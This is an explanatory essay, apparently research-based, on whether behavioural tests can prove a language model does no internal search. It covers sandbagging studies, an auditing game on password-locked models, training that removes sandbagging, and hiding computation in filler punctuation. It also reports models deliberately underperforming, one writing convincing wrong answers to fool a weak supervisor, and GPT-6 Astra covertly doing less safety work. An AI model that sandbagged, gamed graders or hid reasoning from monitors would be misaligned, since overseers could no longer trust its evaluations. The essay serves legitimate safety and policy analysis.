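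Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it by favouring certain positions in the list of answers, rather than by finding the right answer and avoiding it. It chose option E for 31.8% of the questions and option F for 26.1%. On physics questions, its accuracy was 32.7 percentage points higher than without the instruction when the right answer was E, and 22.7 points lower when it was A. Its choices depended little on which answer was right, so its score dropped towards chance but not below it.

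The wording of the instruction partly explains this. When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4%, compared with 54.6% under the ordinary instructions. Phi's accuracy also fell well below chance in every subject except law, where it was still below chance at 8.4%. So both models could avoid right answers, but telling them to "deliberately underperform" didn't make them do so. Llama mostly stayed above chance even with the more explicit instruction.

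Cacioli's follow-up study tested whether Llama chose options by their position or their content. It rotated the options so that every answer moved to a new letter. Under the instruction to underperform, Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it. Its accuracy after the rotation was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. The result for individual questions was less clear, because Llama kept the same letter for only 37.3% of them, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirming that it chose by position.

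Cacioli suggests looking for lopsided answers with a measure called normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k,

where pᵢ is the share of answers at position i. H is 1 if the model uses all k positions equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. Llama's value fell from 0.972 under honest instructions to 0.681 when it was underperforming. But Cacioli could compare the two because he had written both instructions. A tester who suspects sandbagging has no honest run for comparison, and language models often favour certain positions when they are merely unsure. A more capable model might also underperform without this telltale pattern.

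Both studies used knowledge questions. The below-chance test is harder to interpret for planning puzzles, because good lookahead puzzles contain traps. On Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, for example, a short-sighted agent always takes the tempting first push, which a player choosing at random would sometimes avoid. A model with a bad heuristic can therefore score below chance without working out the right answers and deliberately avoiding them.

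The test makes more sense on path-star graphs, where the first nodes of the arms all look equally good. On 100 graphs with five arms each, a guesser gets 20 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A model that gets 8 or fewer right is probably avoiding the correct arm. To do that reliably, it must have worked out which arm leads to the goal, which would be a sign of planning. The tester should shuffle the links and node names so that no accidental pattern explains the score.

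### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic organised a contest to see which detection methods work. A red team trained five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

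The rules ensured that the blue team was looking for a real difference. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test. A benign model could score no more than 5 points below the original model on any test. The blue team also had a weaker model that it knew to be honest, for comparison.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three benign ones. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed but still got only two of the five right.

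| Method | What the testers need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Inputs and outputs | Missed sandbagging and raised many false alarms |
| Prompting for better answers | Inputs and outputs | Unreliable |
| Probes for deception | Activations | Detected one sandbagging model on many tests, but also raised false alarms |
| Training on correct answers to the same test | Ability to train the model | Restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but some benign models improved too |
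| Training on tests where the model was not sandbagging | Ability to train the model | Ineffective |
| Training the model not to refuse | Ability to train the model | Ineffective |

The overall score is weak evidence, since tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues say that they can't estimate error rates from so few models and a single blue team. The comparison between methods is more useful. Reading transcripts and changing prompts had mostly worked in a practice round with simpler models, but detectors can fail against models that someone has prepared to evade them.

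The game is closer to a dishonest developer hiding a model's abilities than to a model choosing to underperform. The red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, so they didn't need to reason about it, which left the blue team no such reasoning to find. A model that reasons about its strategy might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to the tester's methods. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may regain their full performance more easily than models that choose to sandbag.

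Another method is to add a little random noise to a model's weights. Cacioli describes a 2024 finding by Tice and colleagues that this can reveal hidden abilities, because the noise disrupts the underperformance while leaving much of the ability intact. Noise should normally make a model worse, so an improvement is suspicious. Taylor and colleagues tried a similar technique after the game and found it promising, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging.

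### Recovering the ability by training

Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. One example can't teach a model much about a subject, so a large jump suggests that the model already had the ability. But a benign model may also improve, perhaps because it learns from the example how to answer, so testers can remove sandbagging this way without finding out whether there was any.

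The blue team took its examples from a stronger model, which may not exist when the model under test is the best available. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, asked whether weaker supervisors would be enough. They started with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and trained it to give plausible but wrong answers when a system prompt told it to. They used GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B as supervisors. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming.

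The researchers combined supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. The figures come from The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*.

Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers recovered 85–94% of the model's true performance, but fine-tuning on Llama 3.1-8B's answers recovered only 40% in mathematics. Reinforcement learning almost always failed on its own. The model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weak supervisor, so its reward rose but its accuracy did not. Even using ten problems with verified solutions didn't help, because the model hardly ever gave a correct answer that training could reinforce.

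Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88–99%, even with the weaker supervisor. Many of the fine-tuning examples were wrong, but training on them still broke the model's habit of answering wrongly. The model then produced some correct answers of its own, which reinforcement learning could build on.

This depends on a model being unable to distinguish training from deployment. When Ryd and colleagues gave it cues to tell them apart, the recovery rate with the weaker supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. Some models performed well during training and then went back to sandbagging. That is a serious failure if the aim is to make a model work honestly, but it matters less if the aim is only to learn what the model can do, because its correct answers during training already show that. A tester should therefore keep the scores from both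 the training runs and the final test.

These experiments used short problems that the model could answer in one go, rather than planning puzzles. Planning puzzles should be easier in one respect, because a short program can find the right path through a graph and check any answer. The tester can therefore grade every answer correctly, even if the model plans better than people do, and won't reward an answer that merely sounds convincing.

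The harder problem is telling whether training has revealed a hidden ability or taught a new one. Training a model only on one-step puzzles reduces the risk of teaching it to look further ahead, but may not reveal an ability it is hiding. In the auditing game, training on tests where a model was not sandbagging did not restore its performance on the tests where it was. Similarly, a model that holds back only on deep puzzles might answer the one-step puzzles honestly throughout training and continue to hold back on the deep ones.

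The tester could train one copy of the model on a single one-step puzzle and another on a single four-step puzzle, then give both the same new four-step puzzles. Both copies would have learned the answer format. If the second copy did far better, it probably had the ability already, because one example is unlikely to teach a model to trace four links. The tester would need to repeat this with different examples, and with models known to be honest, to learn how large a difference arises by chance. If neither copy improved, the model might lack the ability, or it might have recognised the training as part of the test, so this result would be only limited evidence that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose.

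## What does it prove when a model shows no sign of planning?

A model may show no sign of planning because it relies on heuristics, because its search is too shallow to help, or because it underperforms on purpose. Statistics can help distinguish these cases, but only with assumptions about how the tester chose the problems and how often models hide what they can do. The best evidence that a model does not search comes from its network's design, which limits how much computation it can do in one forward pass.

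### Different programs, same answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an hour's typed conversation by looking up every reply. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list all those in which one side's replies make sense. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

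Block's machine shows that the right behaviour doesn't prove the right internal process. When a model shows no sign of planning, the question is whether missing behaviour proves that the process is missing too. Block thought philosophers had already shown that it doesn't. Hilary Putnam had described people who feel pain but never show it. Block added that a machine could be intelligent but act as if it weren't because it believes that acting intelligently is not in its interest, which researchers would now call sandbagging.

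He also considers fixing this by asking what a system has the capacity to do, rather than what it tends to do. Testers do something similar when they try to close the elicitation gap. But a capacity is what the system would do under the right internal conditions, such as different beliefs or motives, and someone who sees only behaviour can't check whether those conditions hold.

The same point applies to search. Suppose one program gets through mazes by following the right-hand wall. A second program works out several complete routes, estimates their lengths and picks the shortest, but then discards its choice and follows the right-hand wall anyway. Only the second program searches, but both make the same turns in every maze, so no one could tell them apart by their turns, however many mazes they ran.

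It is reasonable to object that training is unlikely to produce a search that has no effect, but this argument is based on how training works rather than on the model's answers. It is also not always reliable, since Leela's network often represented a winning continuation in its middle layers and then played something else.

### How big would the table have to be?

One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it, and his own rough figures support this. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of these make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the table needs (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

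Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts the logic but argues that size matters for evidence. He puts the information capacity of the universe at no more than about 10^120 bits and generously rounds this up to 10^200. Since b bits of conversation can take 2^b forms, even a table that large could cover only about

log₂(10^200) ≈ 670 bits,

by his rounding. At roughly five bits per word, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. His later calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) also allow for the time that signals need to cross such a huge store, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

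If a machine talks sensibly for longer than that, it isn't using a table, but it may not be reasoning either. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes the argument that we could explain how a compact program passes the test only by assuming that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. He finds the idea interesting but takes no position on whether a program's size could settle what kind of mind it has.

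A count for Sokoban shows how far the size argument goes. Take a board with 64 open squares, four boxes and a player. The boxes can occupy any four squares, and the player any of the other 60, so one layout of walls and targets has

C(64, 4) × 60 = 635,376 × 60 ≈ 38 million positions.

The DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has about 1.29 million parameters, which hold about 41 million bits at 32 bits each. A plain table needs two bits per position to store one of four moves, or 76 million bits for this single layout. The four targets can be anywhere, which gives 635,376 layouts even without walls inside the board. Together these have about 24 trillion positions, and a table for them would need more than a million times the network's capacity. Many of the positions could never arise or have no solution, but a table that left out 99.9% of them would still be over a thousand times too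 big.

So the network can't store a separate answer for every position, but it could easily store a rule. "Push the nearest box towards the nearest free target" is a single sentence that suggests what to do in all 24 trillion positions. Block suggested that a practical version of his machine might combine a small table with a bag of tricks. The count doesn't show that a successful network searches, because good heuristics can be compact too.

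The count is even less useful when a model shows no sign of planning. A model that fails every lookahead puzzle has done nothing that a small set of rules couldn't do, so there is no success to explain with a table. A small network also isn't necessarily too simple to search, since a program that tries every route through a maze needs only a few lines of code.

### No signs in 300 trials

Shieber's argument needs a way to get from a sample of conversations to all possible ones. He assumes that the tester draws conversations uniformly at random and requires sensible replies in at least three quarters of them. If a machine could really manage no more than half of all conversations, its chance of passing k of these trials is less than

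e^(−k/16).

For 1,000 trials, this is about 1 in 10^27. For 300 trials, the formula gives about 1 in 140 million, although the paper states 1 in 10 billion. Either way, the risk of error is tiny, but the calculation holds only if the trials are sampled randomly from all the conversations the claim covers.

The 3/n rule for repeated failures at one puzzle also applies when a model shows no sign of planning across many problems. If it shows none on 300 problems, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it would show signs on at most about 1% of similar problems. This 1% is not the probability that the model searches.

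The upper bound applies only if the 300 problems are independent draws from the set that the claim is about. If the tester uses 30 puzzles ten times each, and the model behaves the same way every time it sees a given puzzle, the sample contains only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises to almost 10%. If all the test mazes have fewer than 20 junctions and the model searches only in larger ones, the bound doesn't apply to those larger mazes, however many small ones the tester adds. Similarly, if the model searches only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, the bound doesn't cover prompts with that phrase unless the tester happens to include it.

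Guessing weakens the bound too, because a correct answer isn't always a sign of planning. On path-star graphs with five arms, a model that guesses is right 20% of the time, so a clean result is a score close to 20%, not zero. Suppose a model gets exactly 60 out of 300 graphs right. Sampling error means that its true accuracy could be as high as about 23.8%, at the same 95% confidence. After correcting for guessing, it might really solve

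(0.238 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 5%

of the graphs. The upper bound is five times as high as in the simple case, with the same number of trials.

Requiring strong evidence of planning also makes it more likely that a test will find none. *The Depth Ceiling* credits a model with planning at a given depth only if a guesser would reach the model's score less than once in 100,000 tests. This threshold is sensible for avoiding false claims of planning. But in a test of 300 five-arm graphs, a model that really solved 10% of them and guessed on the rest would usually miss it. Researchers who want to show that a model doesn't plan should report the upper bound on how often it could be planning, not just that it missed a threshold.

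### From a clean record to a probability

A tester can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a model searches. Besides the test results, the tester needs estimates of how likely search was before the test and how often a searching model would give a clean result.

Suppose that search and no search are equally likely at first. Among models that search, 20% hide it perfectly and never show a sign on any test of this kind. The other 80% show a sign on each test with a probability of 5%, independently of the other tests. Models that don't search never show one. After n tests without a sign, the probability that the model searches is

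c / (c + 1), where c = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95^n.

Here c is the chance that a searching model would produce such a record. For a model that doesn't search, the chance is 1.

| Clean tests | Probability that the model searches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 40.4% |
| 50 | 20.7% |
| 100 | 17.0% |
| 300 | 16.7% |
| Any larger number | 16.7% |

The first hundred tests expose most of the searching models that don't hide their search. After that, nearly all the remaining doubt concerns models that do hide it, which by assumption look the same on test 10,000 as on test 1. The probability that the model is searching therefore never falls below 0.2/1.2, or about 17%.

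These inputs are illustrative. Research on sandbagging has shown that models can hide abilities, but not how many searching models would do so perfectly. With even prior odds, the lower limit is about 5% if one searching model in twenty hides perfectly, and 33% if half do. With the original 20% hiding perfectly, the limit rises to 64% if search has a prior probability of 90%, perhaps because the model does well at difficult games.

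A model can "hide" its planning without intending to. The 20% would also include models whose search never affects their answers, like the program that discards its route. Proving that a model never deceives anyone would therefore rule out only some of the cases in that 20%.

The assumption that models without search never show a sign is unrealistic, and relaxing it has a surprising effect. Suppose that such a model, through lucky guesses or effective heuristics, produces a false sign in 1% of tests. It would then have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without one. If the models that hide search still do so perfectly, the probability of search after a flawless record is about

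0.2 / (0.2 + 0.049) ≈ 80%.

Models without search sometimes produce false signs of planning. A tester should know how often this happens, and should be suspicious of a model that never shows any.

More tests of the same kind can't lower the limit, but a different kind of evidence can. Suppose examining the activations would expose three quarters of the models that hide perfectly from behavioural tests. Only 5% of searching models would then escape both methods, so if the examination finds nothing, the probability of search falls from about 17% to 5%.

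### What one forward pass can't compute

Another way to support a claim that a network does no search is to show that it lacks the computation a search would need. The argument starts by modelling computation as a circuit of simple gates, each combining several inputs into one output. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. It measures how many steps must happen one after another, however many others happen at the same time.

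Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a circuit of constant depth can simulate one forward pass of a transformer, though the circuit may get wider as the input gets longer. Its gates can check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on, and the problems such circuits can solve make up the class TC⁰. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is a looser limit than the fixed precision of real models.

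The theorem makes precise NicholasKees and janus's point that the number of layers limits how many steps can run in sequence. If widely believed conjectures about complexity are true, many problems need more sequential steps as they grow. Merrill and Sabharwal list general AI planning among the problems that one forward pass can't solve exactly at every size.

This limit comes from the model's design, so it holds regardless of how the model was trained, whether it is sandbagging, or whether anyone has tested it. In this respect it is much stronger than a test result that shows no sign of planning, but it doesn't show that a transformer never searches.

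The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer might easily solve hard problems when they are small. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) also points out that real models have a maximum input length. And a model that can't solve every planning problem exactly may still solve many of them, or may search and get the wrong answer.

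Short searches fit within constant depth. With four possible moves at each of three steps, there are 64 routes. A wide circuit can evaluate all 64 at once, then pick the best in only a few more steps. The bound limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be, but not how many alternatives the network can compare in parallel.

Layers also don't correspond one-to-one with moves of lookahead. Suppose a network has to follow a chain of links from A to B to C and so on. In the first round, each node can copy the link of the node it points to, so that A now points to C and C to E. In the second round, A can copy C's new link and point to E. The distance doubles each time, so ten rounds could in principle cover 1,024 links. A developer therefore can't argue that a network with 60 layers looks at most 60 moves ahead.

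### Putting a number on depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates limits on opaque serial depth for actual models. This is the length of the longest computation a model can do between points where people can read what it is doing, such as tokens of text. Length is counted in basic operations like additions and multiplications. Adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because the network can add pairs of numbers in parallel, then add pairs of the resulting sums, and so on.

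For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, the upper bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 11,662 steps. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with a billion parameters, has a bound of 4,490. These are generous upper limits, and a single step of lookahead might use up many operations. Even so, they leave plenty of room for a short search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do "a lot of planning" in one forward pass, which is a more modest claim than that it would do none.

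Lookup tables are a problem here too, because a sufficiently large one can replace almost any long computation with a shallow one. A measure based only on a network's answers could therefore make a deep computation look shallow. To avoid this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude circuits vastly larger than the network. They add that a system could still have done sophisticated reasoning even if a table could store all its answers, which is Block's point applied to neural networks.

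A limit found by testing, however, can come from how a model was trained rather than from its design. The small transformers trained from scratch in *The Depth Ceiling* learned to trace up to three steps through a path-star graph, and adding layers didn't get them any further. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o reached five steps, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in the prompt. But the paper cites earlier work in which small transformers traced at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long problems, so the limit of three came from the training method.

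The results for the large models are an even clearer warning. Models trained directly on six-step graphs never did better than guessing, but those trained on five-step graphs could solve six-step ones. A tester who had tried only direct training would have found no sign of planning at six steps, a depth the same kind of model could handle.

### Reasoning outside a single pass

A chain of thought loosens the limit, because the model runs another pass for each token it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the gain depends on how much the model writes. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the model can still solve only a fairly small class of problems. If it grows as a polynomial, such as the square of the length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In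 *The Depth Ceiling*, models that could write out their steps learned to solve 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

The claim that a model does no internal search can still hold if the search takes place in the text it writes. Filler tokens make that harder to check. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 leading models three kinds of reasoning problem and found that meaningless filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 also met a hidden arithmetic condition without doing worse on its main task. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites an earlier result in which counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that required it to link three facts.

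Filler of this sort mostly adds room for parallel work. The formula for Gemma 3 27B gives a limit of more than 11,000 steps, and doubling the length of the text raises it by only 20. But if the model can choose the filler, it could use the choice between a dot and a comma to pass one bit of an intermediate result to the next forward pass. A long series of such choices could carry the steps of a search while looking like punctuation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in principle hide computation in ordinary text so well that nobody could detect it, and they expect that someone could eventually train a model to do so.

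Other designs avoid the limit without producing text. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of values that represent each token and R the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | How the longest unreadable computation grows |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries its internal state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
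| Transformer that feeds its activations back in instead of writing tokens | L × R × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a memory that people can't read and that lasts between requests | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a transformer that runs the same layers in a loop can match any deterministic computation that a chain of thought achieves in the same number of rounds. The Sokoban DRC also repeats its layers and keeps its internal state between moves, so the result for a single transformer pass can't show that the DRC doesn't search.

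The answer can depend on whether the model's intermediate steps count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. Its opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable standard model if people can understand the information passed between rounds, and 28.6 times if they can't. A tester who sees only the finished text can't tell which figure applies, or even that the model works in rounds.

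## Could test results support a legal claim that a model does no internal search?

As of late 2026, no AI law appears to ban internal search or to require developers to disclose whether their models do it. Laws in the EU and several US states require large developers to assess dangerous abilities, and some forbid false statements about the risks. If a future law did restrict search, developers would want to certify that their models don't do it, and courts would have to decide whether test results that show no search can support that claim.

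### Testing duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced ones. The main provision, *Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. The article doesn't mention planning or search.

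The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes in detail how providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that don't follow it must show the European Commission that they comply in another adequate way. The experts who led the drafting expected the rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

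The Code lists "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" and a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories have to consider these abilities when they look for risks, but they may still build models that have them.

Several other provisions address problems that distort planning tests. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise weak elicitation and sandbagging, and must put in at least as much effort as the malicious users they are worried about. Where appropriate, evaluators should receive the model's activations and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It forbids signatories from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission, which helps keep secret puzzles out of the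 next model's training data.

Outside evaluators must normally take part as well. A signatory can go without them if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if the signatory searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026.

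A developer that followed all these rules would have good evidence of how well its model plans, but would not have to find out whether the model searches internally.

### Audits and false statements in the US

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess dangerous capabilities and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved.

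In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to regulate such developers, after California and New York, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* resembles the California law but also requires a yearly independent audit starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires a similar audit.

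The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency. If a developer promised in its framework to test for planning but didn't, the auditor could report that. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to find out how the model works.

California has since created a voluntary system. Senator Jerry McNerney's office says that Senate Bill 813, which takes effect on 1 January, will establish independent organisations to assess AI models. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

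The rules on false statements are the most relevant to a claim about search. Laws in California and Illinois forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. "Our model does no internal search, so it cannot plot against its users" would probably count as such a statement, because both laws define catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control. A false statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A first violation in Illinois can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins.

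Both states also require developers to report when a model deceives them to undermine their controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. They exclude deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore have to report sandbagging on an ordinary capability test, but would not have to report it on a test meant to elicit sandbagging.

### A proposal to ban capable planners

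*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 *Science* paper by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, contains the proposal closest to a ban on search. The proposal concerns long-term planning agents, which the paper defines as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a goal better over a long period.

The argument starts with an agent trained to maximise a reward that people can withhold. If the agent plans far enough ahead, it has an incentive to stop people from interfering with the reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have a similar incentive to deceive people and escape their control.

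Testing whether such an agent would escape human control is either dangerous or uninformative, because the tester has to give it a chance to escape. The agent may take a real chance, while a capable agent may notice that a chance is fake and behave well until a real one comes along. Cohen and colleagues therefore want to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and to strictly control the resources needed to build them.

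It is hard to test which agents are "sufficiently capable", because an agent that hides its intentions could also hide its abilities. Controls on resources partly avoid this problem, because regulators can measure computing power without relying on the agent's behaviour. But a limit based on computing power would also cover powerful models that aren't long-term planners, and it could miss planners that developers had trained more efficiently.

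The definition also depends on what an algorithm was designed to do. Read literally, it might not cover the Sokoban-playing DRC, which learned to plan although nobody designed it to. The DRC is far too weak to be dangerous, but a more powerful network could learn to plan in the same way. A developer could also sell a model that doesn't plan and let customers connect it to a search program, much as chess engines combine a network with separate search, so an effective ban would have to cover the combination.

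Critics can also object that tests sometimes reveal bad behaviour even in models that recognise them. For example, OpenAI's paired coding tasks revealed that GPT-6 Astra covertly did less work on safety research. This is evidence that not every clean result is worthless, but it doesn't rebut the argument about much more capable agents, which might hide such behaviour better.

The ban would also be expensive, because customers want AI agents that can carry out long projects, and developers in countries without a ban could keep building them. Supporters could reply that a single agent beyond human control might do more damage than the ban would cost. Either way, a ban would give developers a strong incentive to show that it doesn't cover their models.

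### What would the certificate mean?

Suppose a law bans internal search in some types of model, and a developer files a certificate stating that its model performs none. A court would first need a definition of internal search.

If "search" means comparing options and choosing the best, every language model searches, because it scores each possible next token and software then usually picks one of the highest-scoring. The definition therefore has to require that the options be plans with more than one future action. It also has to specify where the comparison happens, because in some systems, such as the chess transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues, ordinary code outside the network picks the move.

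A more careful definition might read:

> A model performs internal search if, between two outputs that people can read, it represents at least two alternative sequences of two or more future actions, estimates the outcome of each, and bases its next output on a comparison of those estimates.

Experts could still disagree about whether a network's computation counts as search. In the DRC, routes compete by strength of activation, which is only a rough guide to how good they are. One expert witness could call this search and another could disagree, even if both had seen the same weights. Leela's network is a similar case, because Cruz found signs that it considers two lines of play but none that it compares their outcomes.

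The certificate must also name one version of the model, because developers release versions with different fine-tuning, tools and safety restrictions. It should expire when the developer retrains that version, because further training could teach it to search.

### Who has to prove it?

If a government accuses a developer of filing a false certificate, the government would normally have to prove that the model does search. If the law worked like the approval of new medicines, then before selling a model, the developer would have to prove that it doesn't search. When the evidence is inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses, so the same test results could lead to opposite outcomes under the two systems.

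There is a good argument for placing the burden of proof on the developer, which has the weights, the training records and the money to investigate. An outsider who can only send prompts to the model has little chance of proving what happens inside it.

Whether test results are enough also depends on the standard of proof. In most American civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Some claims, often including fraud, require "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts rarely attach numbers to these standards, but 50%, 75% and 95% can serve as rough illustrations.

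Clean results can't rule out models that search but never show it in tests. Suppose that p is the probability that the model searches, as judged before testing, and that s is the probability of no search that the court requires. Even after an unlimited number of clean tests, the developer meets the standard only if the share of searching models that hide it perfectly is no more than

((1 − p) / p) × ((1 − s) / s).

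This assumes that models without search never show a false sign of planning. The table gives the largest share that each standard would allow.

| Standard of proof | If search was 50% likely before testing | If search was 90% likely before testing |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not (50%) | 100% | 11% |
| Clear and convincing (75%) | 33% | 3.7% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (95%) | 5.3% | 0.6% |

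Nobody knows the true share, and experts may disagree about how likely search was in the first place. A developer with a weak model might persuade a court that search is unlikely. The developer of a model that plays excellent chess without writing anything down would find this much harder.

### Would a judge admit the test?

A judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. American federal courts follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. The Court suggested that judges consider whether scientists can test the method and have done so, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Judges can weigh these factors flexibly.

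Black-box tests for planning do reasonably well on the first two criteria, because researchers can repeat them and criticise the results, and have published many such tests. They do worse on standards, because testers choose different puzzles, prompts and numbers of attempts, and worst on error rates.

To measure how often a test misses search, researchers need models that they already know to search. Very few networks come close, and experts still disagree about the DRC. Suppose that researchers had five such models and the test correctly identified all of them. With 95% confidence, the test's true miss rate could still be as high as

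1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%.

They would need about 300 such models, with no misses, to lower this limit to 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to similar models. A low miss rate on small networks that play Sokoban would not show how often the test misses search in a large language model, especially one that recognises tests.

A judge might admit a model's test scores but exclude an expert's conclusion that the model does no internal search. The expert could testify that the model did no better than guessing on 300 graphs, which is a straightforward measurement. The conclusion requires inferring how the model works from how it behaves. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the US Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between it and the data is too wide.

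The states that regulate AI developers have their own rules of evidence. Courts in Illinois and New York admit evidence based on a new scientific method only if the relevant experts generally accept the method, and California applies a similar test. Since researchers don't agree that black-box tests can establish the absence of search, the certificate would probably be no easier to admit in those states than in federal court.

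### If it were an advertisement

A developer could also put "no internal search" on its website to attract cautious customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. The FTC can therefore act against an unsupported claim without proving that it is false, which spares it much of the difficulty of finding out what happens inside the model.

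What counts as a reasonable basis depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that claims to have a particular kind of evidence, as in "laboratory tests prove", must have that evidence.

A developer would have a weak defence if it relied only on black-box results to claim that its model does no internal search. If the claim were false, it could lead customers to trust the model with tasks they would otherwise supervise. Experts would also expect the developer to examine the weights and activations before making a claim about internal computation, and it could do so because it has access to both.

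In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was only 53% accurate on general text and that the company had developed it mainly for academic writing. A developer that had tested a model only on small graphs would stretch the evidence in a similar way by claiming that the model does no internal search.

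### What diesel cars can teach

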